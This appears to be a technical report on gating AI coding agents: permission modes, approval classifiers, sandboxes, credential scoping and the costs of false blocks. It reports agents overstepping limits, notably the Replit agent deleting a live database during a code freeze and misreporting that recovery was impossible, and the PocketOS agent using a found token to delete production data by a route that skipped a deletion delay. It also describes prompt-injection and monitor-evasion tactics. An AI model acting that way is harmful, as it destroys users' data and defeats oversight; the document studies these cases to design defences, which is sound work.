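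The classifier blocked actions more readily in high-risk environments than in low-risk ones, but it was not much more accurate. The rate of missed blocks fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the rate of false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks, a difference of four tasks.

A fixed rule would do better on many of these requests, because the runtime can look up who owns a job, as Agent-C does with a customer's order.

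### When the command hides its effect

Neither a person nor a classifier can judge a harm that the command's text doesn't show, as with the helper command in Cordon's test. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, the usual command for this. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, and in one project that file might include an instruction to delete the source code too.

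*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that works much like Cordon but decides after every command whether to keep its changes. Caper runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model then makes the decision based on the user's request and a short report of these effects.

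The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command. The table shows the results when the same model decided with different information.

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
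| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the model could prevent harm only by blocking harmless actions too. Predicting the effects stopped slightly more harm than observing them, but did not reduce the false blocks. With Claude Code's auto mode, which also decides from text, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That figure isn't a fair measure of Anthropic's product, because the researchers ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. But when they replaced auto mode with Caper, keeping the same agent and model, harm fell to 6.9%.

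The decision also has to come from outside the agent. Another system in the test, YoloFS, showed the agent what its command had changed and left the agent to undo any damage, but harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks.

The researchers designed these tasks themselves, and the hidden harm was always a change to a local file, the kind of harm Caper's report shows best. None of the tools tried to detect the sandbox and behave well inside it, as an attacker's might. Caper also can't try out an action on an outside service. Willison worries that a package's instructions might tell an agent in auto mode to first run a second package that steals data. The command would look like ordinary setup, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it. A sandbox could reveal the theft, but only if the package attempts it during the trial run.

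### Giving each decider its own condition

For the inactive accounts, code should check the backup and each customer's last login, because both are recorded in a database. A classifier can screen the many small commands that no rule covers. The manager should then get a single request to confirm whether the company wants these accounts deleted, because neither the code nor the classifier can determine that. The request should show her the forty names and the result of the trial deletion instead of a command.

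Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its testers reviewed requests poorly when the dangerous one looked like dozens of others. A manager who gets one request a week, with its consequences clearly explained, ought to do better than 13.6%, but none of these experiments tested that.

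## Stage gates in deployed systems

Current products mostly gate an agent by the kind of action it proposes, such as a read, an edit, a deletion or a network connection. None of the three products below checks by default that a backup exists before a deletion, so a developer who wants that check has to add it.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

A permission mode in Claude Code sets what the agent may do without asking the user. Anthropic offers six.

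| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files inside the project folder |
| Plan | Explore and write a plan, but not edit until the user approves it |
| Auto | Whatever the rules or the classifier allow |
| Don't ask | Only what Manual mode allows or the user approved in advance, with everything else refused |
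| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

Claude Code's default permission mode has changed quickly. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless an organisation chooses otherwise. Since version 2.1.302, unattended runs started by a script begin in Manual mode, and the runtime refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. If a developer chooses auto mode for such a run, the runtime refuses blocked actions and the agent keeps working, whereas repeated blocks ended the run in the original design.

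Plan mode comes closest to staged execution. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, and the runtime blocks edits until the user approves the plan. This block doesn't apply in terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available. By default, the classifier determines which shell commands can run during planning, so a misclassified command could still change something.

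When the user approves the plan, she also chooses the mode for the work that follows. The approval opens the whole next stage, whereas CaMeL's interpreter would limit the agent to the planned steps. A call outside the plan faces only the ordinary checks of the new mode. The user can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally switches modes, approves the plan while the approval question is on the screen.

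### Codex's sandbox and GitLab's categories

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one setting for what a command can reach and another for when the agent must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the first as the sandbox mode and the second as the approval policy. In June 2026, Codex recommended these settings for a folder under version control:

- Commands can write only inside the project folder and have no network access.
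- The agent works freely within those limits, and asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network.

For other folders, Codex recommended read-only access.

The operating system enforces the sandbox, so the limits apply even to commands nobody has examined. A script running without network access can't upload a secret, even if the command looked harmless to the person who approved it. A user can switch off approvals and keep the sandbox, or switch off both with an option whose short name is `--yolo`.

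By default, the user answers Codex's approval requests, but can send eligible ones to a reviewing model instead. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Codex also requests approval before calling any connected app's tool that the provider has labelled destructive. That protection depends on the label, so it has the same weakness as the Model Context Protocol's hints.

GitLab, a platform for storing and releasing code, sorts an agent's tools into read, write and delete. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* covers this feature, which was still in beta in June 2026. An administrator can allow a tool, require approval for each use, or deny it, which hides it from the agent. A project's rules can be stricter than those of the group it belongs to, but not looser. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

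GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about whether tools need approval by default. Its table of defaults lists writes and deletions as requiring approval, but a later passage states that any tool without a rule is allowed. Administrators should therefore set the rules explicitly.

### From a code change to a release

Software teams already had stage gates before they had agents. A typical change goes through these steps:

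1. A developer edits the code on a branch, a separate line of work.
2. Automated tests run on the branch.
3. A colleague reviews the proposed change, called a pull request.
4. Someone merges it into the main branch.
5. The team deploys the new version to its customers.

A pull request doesn't change the main codebase until it is merged, so an agent can do a lot of work before anyone needs to check it. Anthropic reports that the robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and that its engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning.

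This works only if the agent can't open the later gates itself. The default rules for Claude Code's classifier list many ways the agent might try. The classifier should block it from merging a pull request that no person has approved, approving its own pull request, or switching off the automated tests. It should also block deployments to production and comments such as `/deploy` that make another program start one. The rules cover forcing a test to pass only if the test guards security, so the human reviewer has to notice if the agent has weakened an ordinary test.

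Claude Code lets the agent push code straight to the main branch by default. In a project that deploys every change to that branch, such a push could release code without review. Branch protection prevents this. It's a setting on the server that stores the code, so it applies whatever mode the agent is in, but somebody has to turn it on.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

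Lemkin had announced a code freeze and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in the conversation. Replit had no setting to enforce one and no mode for planning without making changes. The app also used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

Replit had a way to restore earlier versions of the database. The agent told Lemkin that it wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent also claimed to have destroyed "months of work" on a project that had taken nine days. Its explanation that it had panicked is as unreliable as these claims as evidence of the cause.

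Replit accepted the blame, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated the two databases and announced a planning-only mode. According to its current documentation, Replit's agent can read a copy of the production database but can't change the database itself. That restriction would have stopped the deletion even if the agent ignored its instructions.

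A planning-only mode would have helped only if Lemkin had stayed in it throughout the freeze, and SaaStr doubts that such a mode really enforces a freeze. Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block an action, even if its other rules would allow it. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and the runtime may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. That could matter in a case like Lemkin's, since he had worked with the agent for more than 100 hours. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that denies the action in every mode.

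The agent's work can still affect the live database when the user publishes the app, because Replit then applies the development database's structural changes to production, including deleted tables and columns. The user's decision to publish is the gate, but she may be checking the app's new screens and not the changes to its database.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that a set of credentials didn't match. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened next:

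1. The agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.
2. It looked for a way to log in and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
3. It sent Railway one command from the shell. Railway deleted the production volume, and the backups stored with it became unavailable. This took nine seconds.

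The agent was given written rules against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

Railway's dashboard had a gate that delayed deletions by 48 hours and let the user cancel them in that time. The agent used the API instead, which deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account, which differs from Crane's on two points.

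Crane complains that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that this option wasn't obvious when creating a token. In both versions, PocketOS had no way to limit an ordinary token to managing domains. If the company had needed to change its live service's domains, a token limited to the production environment might still have allowed the deletion.

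The only usable backup Crane found was three months old, and he published his account before Railway had recovered anything. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and reports that the customer now has all its data back.

A gate on a deletion tool wouldn't have stopped the agent, because it used the shell. Codex's default sandbox would have blocked the connection until someone approved it, and that person would at least have seen the word `volumeDelete`. Claude Code's auto mode allows an agent to read a password from a common type of settings file and send it to the matching service, so the use of the token might not have been flagged. Another default rule blocks the deletion of stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, but the classifier would have had to apply it correctly. A token that worked only in the test environment would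 have stopped the deletion without relying on anyone's judgement.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The delay gives the customer two days to notice and undo a mistaken deletion, but doesn't prevent one.

Abdelwahab also claims that an agent can't go rogue through Railway's server for AI tools, because the server offers only a fixed set of them. That may be true, but the PocketOS agent could have had access to that server and still used the shell with the token it found.

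### The disputed Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, what they are spending. The Financial Times, citing employees, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate an environment. The Decoder reported that the outage lasted 13 hours.

Amazon blames the outage on user error. It says someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It adds that the outage affected one service in one region and that no customer asked about it.

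According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that there had been two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon rejects the claim that a second event affected AWS. In a narrower statement in The Decoder, it denies only that the second incident affected a customer-facing AWS service.

Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, a summary of press coverage. If so, Kiro had an approval gate, and either someone approved the action or the gate wasn't in use. Amazon concedes that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the reported deletion, whoever was at fault.

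After the outage, Amazon required peer review for access to production. That alone might not have prevented the outage, because a colleague can approve access for a repair without knowing that the agent plans to delete the environment to make it. The review would have to cover the proposed action. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

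### Withholding credentials until the right stage

A shell and a token were enough for the PocketOS agent to delete volumes, though nobody had given it a tool for that. If an agent can run commands, it can use any credential it can read to do everything that credential permits. A stage gate therefore has to withhold credentials as well as tools.

Agents can find credentials in many places, including settings files, command-line programs that are already logged in, and the user's browser. A cloud server may also supply credentials to any program that requests them from a fixed local address. An agent on that server can then act with all of the server's permissions. Claude Code has blocked these requests by default since version 2.1.257.

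Codex's cloud version makes a project's secrets available only during setup, when scripts can use them and the network, for example to install private packages. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, so a planted instruction can't make the agent leak them. By default, it also cuts off the network before the agent starts.

This suits coding tasks that need no credentials after setup, but the account deletion needs a powerful one near the end. For such a task, the runtime can hold the credentials itself and attach the right one to each call after the gate has passed it, as it does with Leong's tokens. Each stage should also have a different credential:

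- The search gets a login that can only read.
- The backup gets one that can add new backups but can't delete old ones.
- The deletion gets a login that can run a single database procedure. That procedure deletes only accounts on the approved list, and the login expires after 30 minutes.

If text in a customer's notes causes the agent to attempt a deletion during the search, the database will reject it, even if the agent has gained shell access. The separate logins also limit the damage from a mistake in the runtime. If the runtime moves to the deletion stage too early, the procedure finds no approved list and deletes nothing.

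### The account deletion, stage by stage

With these credentials, the full task could have six stages.

| Stage | Tools available | Condition to proceed | Source of the evidence | Who decides | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | `find_accounts` | Every account has had no login for a year, and the total is below a set limit | Login records, which the runtime reads itself | Code | Stop and report the accounts that don't qualify |
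| Back up | `back_up` | The backup contains every account on the list, and a test restore works | The backup system's record | Code | Try again twice, then stop |
| Rehearse | `delete_on_copy` | The trial removed the listed accounts and nothing else | A comparison of the copy before and after | Code | Discard the copy and stop |
| Approve | None | The company wants these accounts deleted | The manager's signed answer to a request with the names, the definition of "inactive" and the trial result | Manager | Stop if she refuses or doesn't answer in time |
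| Delete | `delete_in_production` | The approval is valid, and each account is still inactive and unchanged since the backup | The approval service and the live database, at the moment of deletion | Code | Skip any account that has changed, and cancel the whole deletion if the approval has lapsed or the count is wrong |
| Notify | `notify` | Each message goes to a customer whose account the database has deleted | The database's record of the deletion | Code | Hold messages to anyone else, and resend failed ones without duplicates |

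The agent has little freedom in this design, and an ordinary script could do most of the work. An agent is more useful when the search requires judgement, such as reading support tickets to find out whether a customer plans to return. The search gate can't check that judgement with login dates, so the request sent to the manager should include the agent's reason for each account. The request should also define "inactive", because code can't determine whether the company meant one year without a login or two.

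### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations decide in advance when an agent needs a person's approval, such as before irreversible actions like permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also recommends checking that this oversight keeps working, since people tend to trust a system that has been reliable so far. The framework is voluntary, though companies may have other legal duties.

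Vendors give similar advice. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends a policy outside the model that blocks every tool call it doesn't explicitly allow, and a human checkpoint before high-risk changes. It defines five levels of maturity for organisations. At the lowest, the agent itself decides which tools it may use, and high-risk deletions run without review. Human checkpoints first appear at the fourth level. AWS sells the products it recommends for these controls, but a company could build the same gates with other products.

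Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers only high-risk systems. These include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and some safety components of machines. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, stop the system safely, and guard against relying on it too much.

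Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the power to reverse an output is little use when an agent's action is irreversible, so a provider of a high-risk agent may need an approval gate to make oversight effective.

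These duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review, postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. An agent that deletes inactive customer accounts probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 wouldn't require the company to have a manager approve the deletion even once the duties apply.

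## What gating costs in finished tasks, time and interruptions

Every gate on the account deletion costs something, even when nothing is wrong with the accounts on the list:

- A false block stops a sound deletion, and an engineer has to find out why.
- Waiting holds the agent up until the manager reads her request, which may be the next morning.
- A classifier or reviewing model adds model calls to every action it checks.
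- Retries use up time and tokens when the agent keeps proposing a call that the gate refuses.
- An abandoned task leaves the accounts in place and wastes the work already done.

### When a gate pays

A developer can weigh these costs against the harm that the gate prevents. Let `q` be the chance that an action is harmful, `d` the share of harmful actions that the gate stops, and `L` the loss from one harmful action. On the other side, `f` is the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks, `B` is the full cost of one such block, including retries and abandoned work, and `c` is the cost of one check, including any wait for an answer. On average, the gate pays when:

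```
q × d × L  >  (1 − q) × f × B  +  c
```

As an invented example, suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the gate stops 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Each false block costs $50 of an engineer's time, and each check costs five cents. Together, false blocks and checks cost about $1.05 per action, so the gate breaks even when a harmful action would cost about $1,166. Deleting a paying customer's account could easily cost more than that, but a badly named file wouldn't.

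False blocks make up 95% of the cost in this example. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $1,166 |
| The gate blocks 0.2% of harmless actions instead of 2% | $167 |
| The gate stops 99% of harmful actions instead of 90% | $1,060 |
| Each check costs $1 because a person does it | $2,221 |
| One action in 100 is harmful | $116 |
| One action in 10,000 is harmful | $11,666 |

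Cutting false blocks helps far more here than catching the last few harmful actions. The last row also means a gate becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless the developer reserves it for actions with a large `L`.

The same arithmetic can compare two gates. By Anthropic's figures, the quick pass of Claude Code's classifier blocks about 10 percentage points more of the harmful actions than the full process, but also about 8 points more of the harmless ones. With `q` and `B` as in the example, the stricter quick pass is worth using only where a harmful action would cost more than roughly $39,000. A harmful action on a production database could cost that much, but most shell commands could not.

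A second gate helps only by stopping harm that the first would have missed. In Anthropic's study with hired testers, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked six of those 116. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and it costs 50 cents to have a person read each request, adding a reader who performs like the testers breaks even when the average dangerous command would cause a loss of about $88,000, even if the reader never blocks anything harmless. A more careful reader would lower that figure.

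The formula leaves out the work of building and maintaining the gate. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. If that work costs $5,000 a year and the gate checks 10,000 actions in that time, it adds 50 cents to each check. The break-even loss in the example then rises to about $1,721.

The formula also uses averages, so a company that couldn't survive a single bad deletion should gate deletions well below the break-even point. `q` and `d` are the hardest numbers to measure because harmful actions are rare. `f` is easier, since a developer can run the gate for a few weeks in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked, then review the log.

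### How false blocks add up

Even a low false-block rate can interrupt many runs when each run has to pass several gates. If a harmless run meets ten gates, and each blocks it 2% of the time independently of the others, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Real gates aren't independent, so the share of runs interrupted could be anywhere from 2%, if all ten gates misfire on the same few unusual runs, to 20%, if no two ever misfire on the same run.

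One gate that checks many calls has the same effect. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% for its classifier's full process, and fifty independent checks at that rate would also interrupt about 18% of harmless runs. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one denial. That figure includes correct denials as well as false ones, so the share of sessions with a false block must be lower.

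### The monitor that fired on 29.3% of harmless runs

In their study of guards on database writes, Zheng and colleagues cite a much worse figure, writing that formal monitors catch most attacks but fire on 29.3% of benign runs. That figure comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), and it means something narrower than the citation suggests.

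Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on existing recordings of AgentDojo benchmark runs, without running any agents themselves. Each rule requires an approval before a risky type of action, such as a deletion, a payment or a message to an outsider. At least one rule fired in 36 of the 123 harmless runs by GPT-4o (29%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. The rules also fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks.

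The harmless runs broke the rules because AgentDojo gives the user only one message, at the start. The user can't approve anything after that, so every payment counts as unapproved. The share of harmless runs that broke the rules was 79.2% on banking tasks, which involve many legitimate payments, and 11.1% on travel tasks. A live gate would have asked the user, who would presumably have said yes. The 29.3% is therefore closer to the share of runs that would have triggered an approval request than to a false-block rate, and nobody measured how many tasks would have failed. Even so, Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for flagging runs for human review but not for blocking them.

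Making the payment rule fire only if the payee had never appeared in the customer's account data reduced false alarms. On banking tasks, 24% of harmless runs set off the rule, down from 44%, but it caught 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. With the example's other numbers, the break-even loss falls from about $27,800 to $17,200 per run, so the change is worth making despite the extra missed attacks. The 24% is based on only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 banking runs by many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

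Making a rule more precise can also create a new weakness. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that listed the attacker as a known payee, the new rule missed 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made, which caused no additional false alarms.

### What stricter rules do to finished tasks

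Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, measured how much work still gets done as a policy gets stricter. They replayed scripted sequences of tool calls, such as editing configuration files or running a build, with simulated tools. They turned 20% of the eligible calls into misuse, for example by pointing a file path outside the project, and made some tools time out or fail. They tested five policies, each adding to the one before, on five sets of tasks with three levels of tool failure and three random seeds, for a total of 225 runs, or 45 per policy.

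| Policy | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks finished | Retry amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.774 |
| Check the form of the arguments | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.344 |
| Also allow or forbid whole tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.344 |
| Also limit argument values, calls and retries | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 1.689 |
| Also require approvals and remove secrets from outputs | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.378 |

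Retry amplification is the number of calls executed divided by the minimum the task needs. Its fall from 3.774 to 1.378 may overstate the saving, because a run that stops early also makes fewer calls. Dividing amplification by the success rate roughly estimates the calls made per finished task, which rise from about 11 times the minimum to about 21 times.

The success rates exaggerate what a real agent would lose, because the test had no model to read why the policy refused a call and try a permitted alternative. Finished tasks fell from 16 of 45 to 6 and then to 3, and the last drop is small enough to be chance. But Sigdel and Baral show that the rules at the top of the table, which reduced finished tasks least, prevented none of the injected misuse, so a developer can't prevent it by adding only those rules.

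Live agents lost much less in *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model ran in a coding program such as Claude Code or Codex and had three attempts per task under each of three policies. The first policy had no restrictions, the second took away administrator rights, and the third, strict policy also made most system files read-only and limited the network to a fixed list of sites. The operating system enforced these limits without notice, so an agent learned of one only when a command failed.

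Under the strict policy, every model finished fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points and its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Part of each drop in success was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something that the strict policy forbids. On the other 82 tasks, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. The table shows how those runs ended.

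| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights alone accounts for about three quarters of the loss. The agents hardly ever gave up sooner because of a restriction. They kept going until they ran out of time or produced something wrong, which is worse than stopping. Runs in which an agent hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals.

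Davidovich and colleagues ran two of the tasks 100 times under each of two policies with GPT-5.6 Luna. The strict policy roughly tripled the median cost of a run on both tasks, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a tool from source when it couldn't install it. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task, where the workarounds succeeded, but fell from 90% to 29% on the other, where failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

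A developer can predict much of a gate's effect on success and costs before deploying it. Terminal-Bench comes with a working solution for each task, and on 50 of the 82 tasks that solution still worked under the strict policy. On those tasks, success barely changed and costs rose by about 14%. On the other 32, where Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new solution to fit the policy, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and costs rose to about 2.6 times their previous level. A company could similarly replay its past successful jobs through a new gate to see which ones fail. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the restrictions' drawbacks, so their results can't show whether the restrictions were worth having.

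### Model calls and waiting

A gate written in ordinary code adds almost no computation to a run, but having a model review every action can double it. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), two small open models did customer service tasks from τ-bench, with and without a review of each action by the same model. The reviewed agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. These figures overstate what the review itself added, because the reviewed agents also had a separate planning step.

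Sah and colleagues conclude that agents seldom recover from a block, with success rates of roughly 5% to 21% afterwards. But these agents seldom succeeded even without a block. In the reviewed runs with no tool error, the success rate was 18.7% with a block and 21.3% without one, so blocked runs were only slightly more likely to fail. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that nobody has independently replicated Sah and colleagues' finding and rates its certainty as very low.

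Anthropic says Claude Code's classifier adds a small number of tokens per tool call. In August 2026 it began covering the cost of these tokens for users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

Waiting for a person usually takes longer than waiting for a model. Anthropic acknowledges that under Claude Code's earlier default of manual approval, a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it had produced three pull requests by 5 a.m. If the agent had needed approval at 10:05, it would have done nothing until he returned.

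Anthropic has published two figures on what its users gained by switching to auto mode. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Most of that increase comes from removing the routine requests that used to interrupt it. The figure also doesn't separate useless interruptions from those that would have prevented a mistake, and switching off every check would presumably raise it further.

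Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say whether it compared them with other users or with their own earlier work. If it compared them with other users, those who turned auto mode on may already have been the heaviest users, since it was optional on those plans. If it compared the same people before and after the switch, they may also have moved to better models.

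Users also choose the mode to suit the work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. The Nuro engineer does the same when Claude reviews his colleagues' code. Slow, careful work ends up in the other modes, which makes auto mode look faster. A count of pull requests also ignores their size and quality. To measure the effect properly, Anthropic would have to assign developers or tasks to modes at random.

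Auto mode is itself a gate, so neither figure measures the burden of gating compared with having no gate. The figures do make it plausible that asking a person about every action is an inefficient way to gate an agent.

### When a refusal helps the agent finish

In one of Sah and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent tried to change a booking before identifying the customer. The gate blocked the change and returned a message that the agent first had to identify the customer by passport, or by email and ZIP code. The agent apologised, asked for those details and completed the task.

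A gate can raise the success rate if the forbidden action would have spoiled the result and the agent can do what the gate requires. That probably explains why the airline gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* raised success, while the call-level gate in the banking experiment barely changed it. Agent-C's gain may be partly due to how its test counted success.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested how much the wording of a gate's refusal matters. Five Qwen models each did 278 customer service tasks under three conditions: no gate, a gate that reported only that the call had not run, and a gate that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

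| | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later done properly | | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The bare refusal lowered success by more than chance would explain. With the hint, the loss was about half as large, but both that loss and the difference between the two kinds of refusal could be noise. The hint reduced repeated attempts. Neither version did better than having no gate, perhaps because there was little to correct. Sankar and colleagues found that without a gate, forbidden calls took effect in only 28 of 1,390 runs.

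*MetaPermit* (2026) reports a larger gain after rerunning 70 cases in which a gate had refused a call during an attack. When the refusal explained which condition had failed, the agent still finished the user's task in half of the cases with a refusal, more often than with a generic refusal or none at all. No attack succeeded. The cases were chosen because they had led to a refusal, so the wording had more chance to matter than it would in ordinary use.

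An explanation doesn't help if the agent can't meet the condition. In a second test, on tasks with prompt injections, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read but not write, and gave them no way to get write permission. Successful direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on harmless telecom tasks, which rarely need a write, stayed at about 75%. Agents would need an approval step to do most of the lost work, because a better-worded explanation wouldn't let them write.

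Some agents also fail to correct a call after a clear explanation. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a refusal that named the call's missing fields. One model sent the same faulty call four times, and another tried four more wrong versions. The paper attributes this to the model copying the failed call, which stays in the conversation, so improving the message does little. Making the server accept harmless variations in how the call was written helped more, as it prevents the false block.

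Even stronger models can't always repair a rejected plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested four models on planning tasks in which they could revise a rejected plan up to twice. On easy and medium tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol and two other recent models ended with nearly faultless plans. On the hardest set, all four models still had poor plans after the revisions. Feedback helped when a model had missed a fact, but not when it was unable to solve the problem.

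Sometimes the runtime can compute the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable. They ran it afterwards on the recorded refusals, so no agent received its suggestions. Only 252 of the 1,613 refusals came from wrong argument values, which editing a call can fix. The program found an acceptable change for 88 of those, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the changes redirected a refund to the original payment method.

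Suppose the backup of the forty inactive accounts missed one. The refusal message could identify the missing account and include either an instruction to back it up and try again or, if the manager's approval allows a partial deletion, an option to delete the other thirty-nine.
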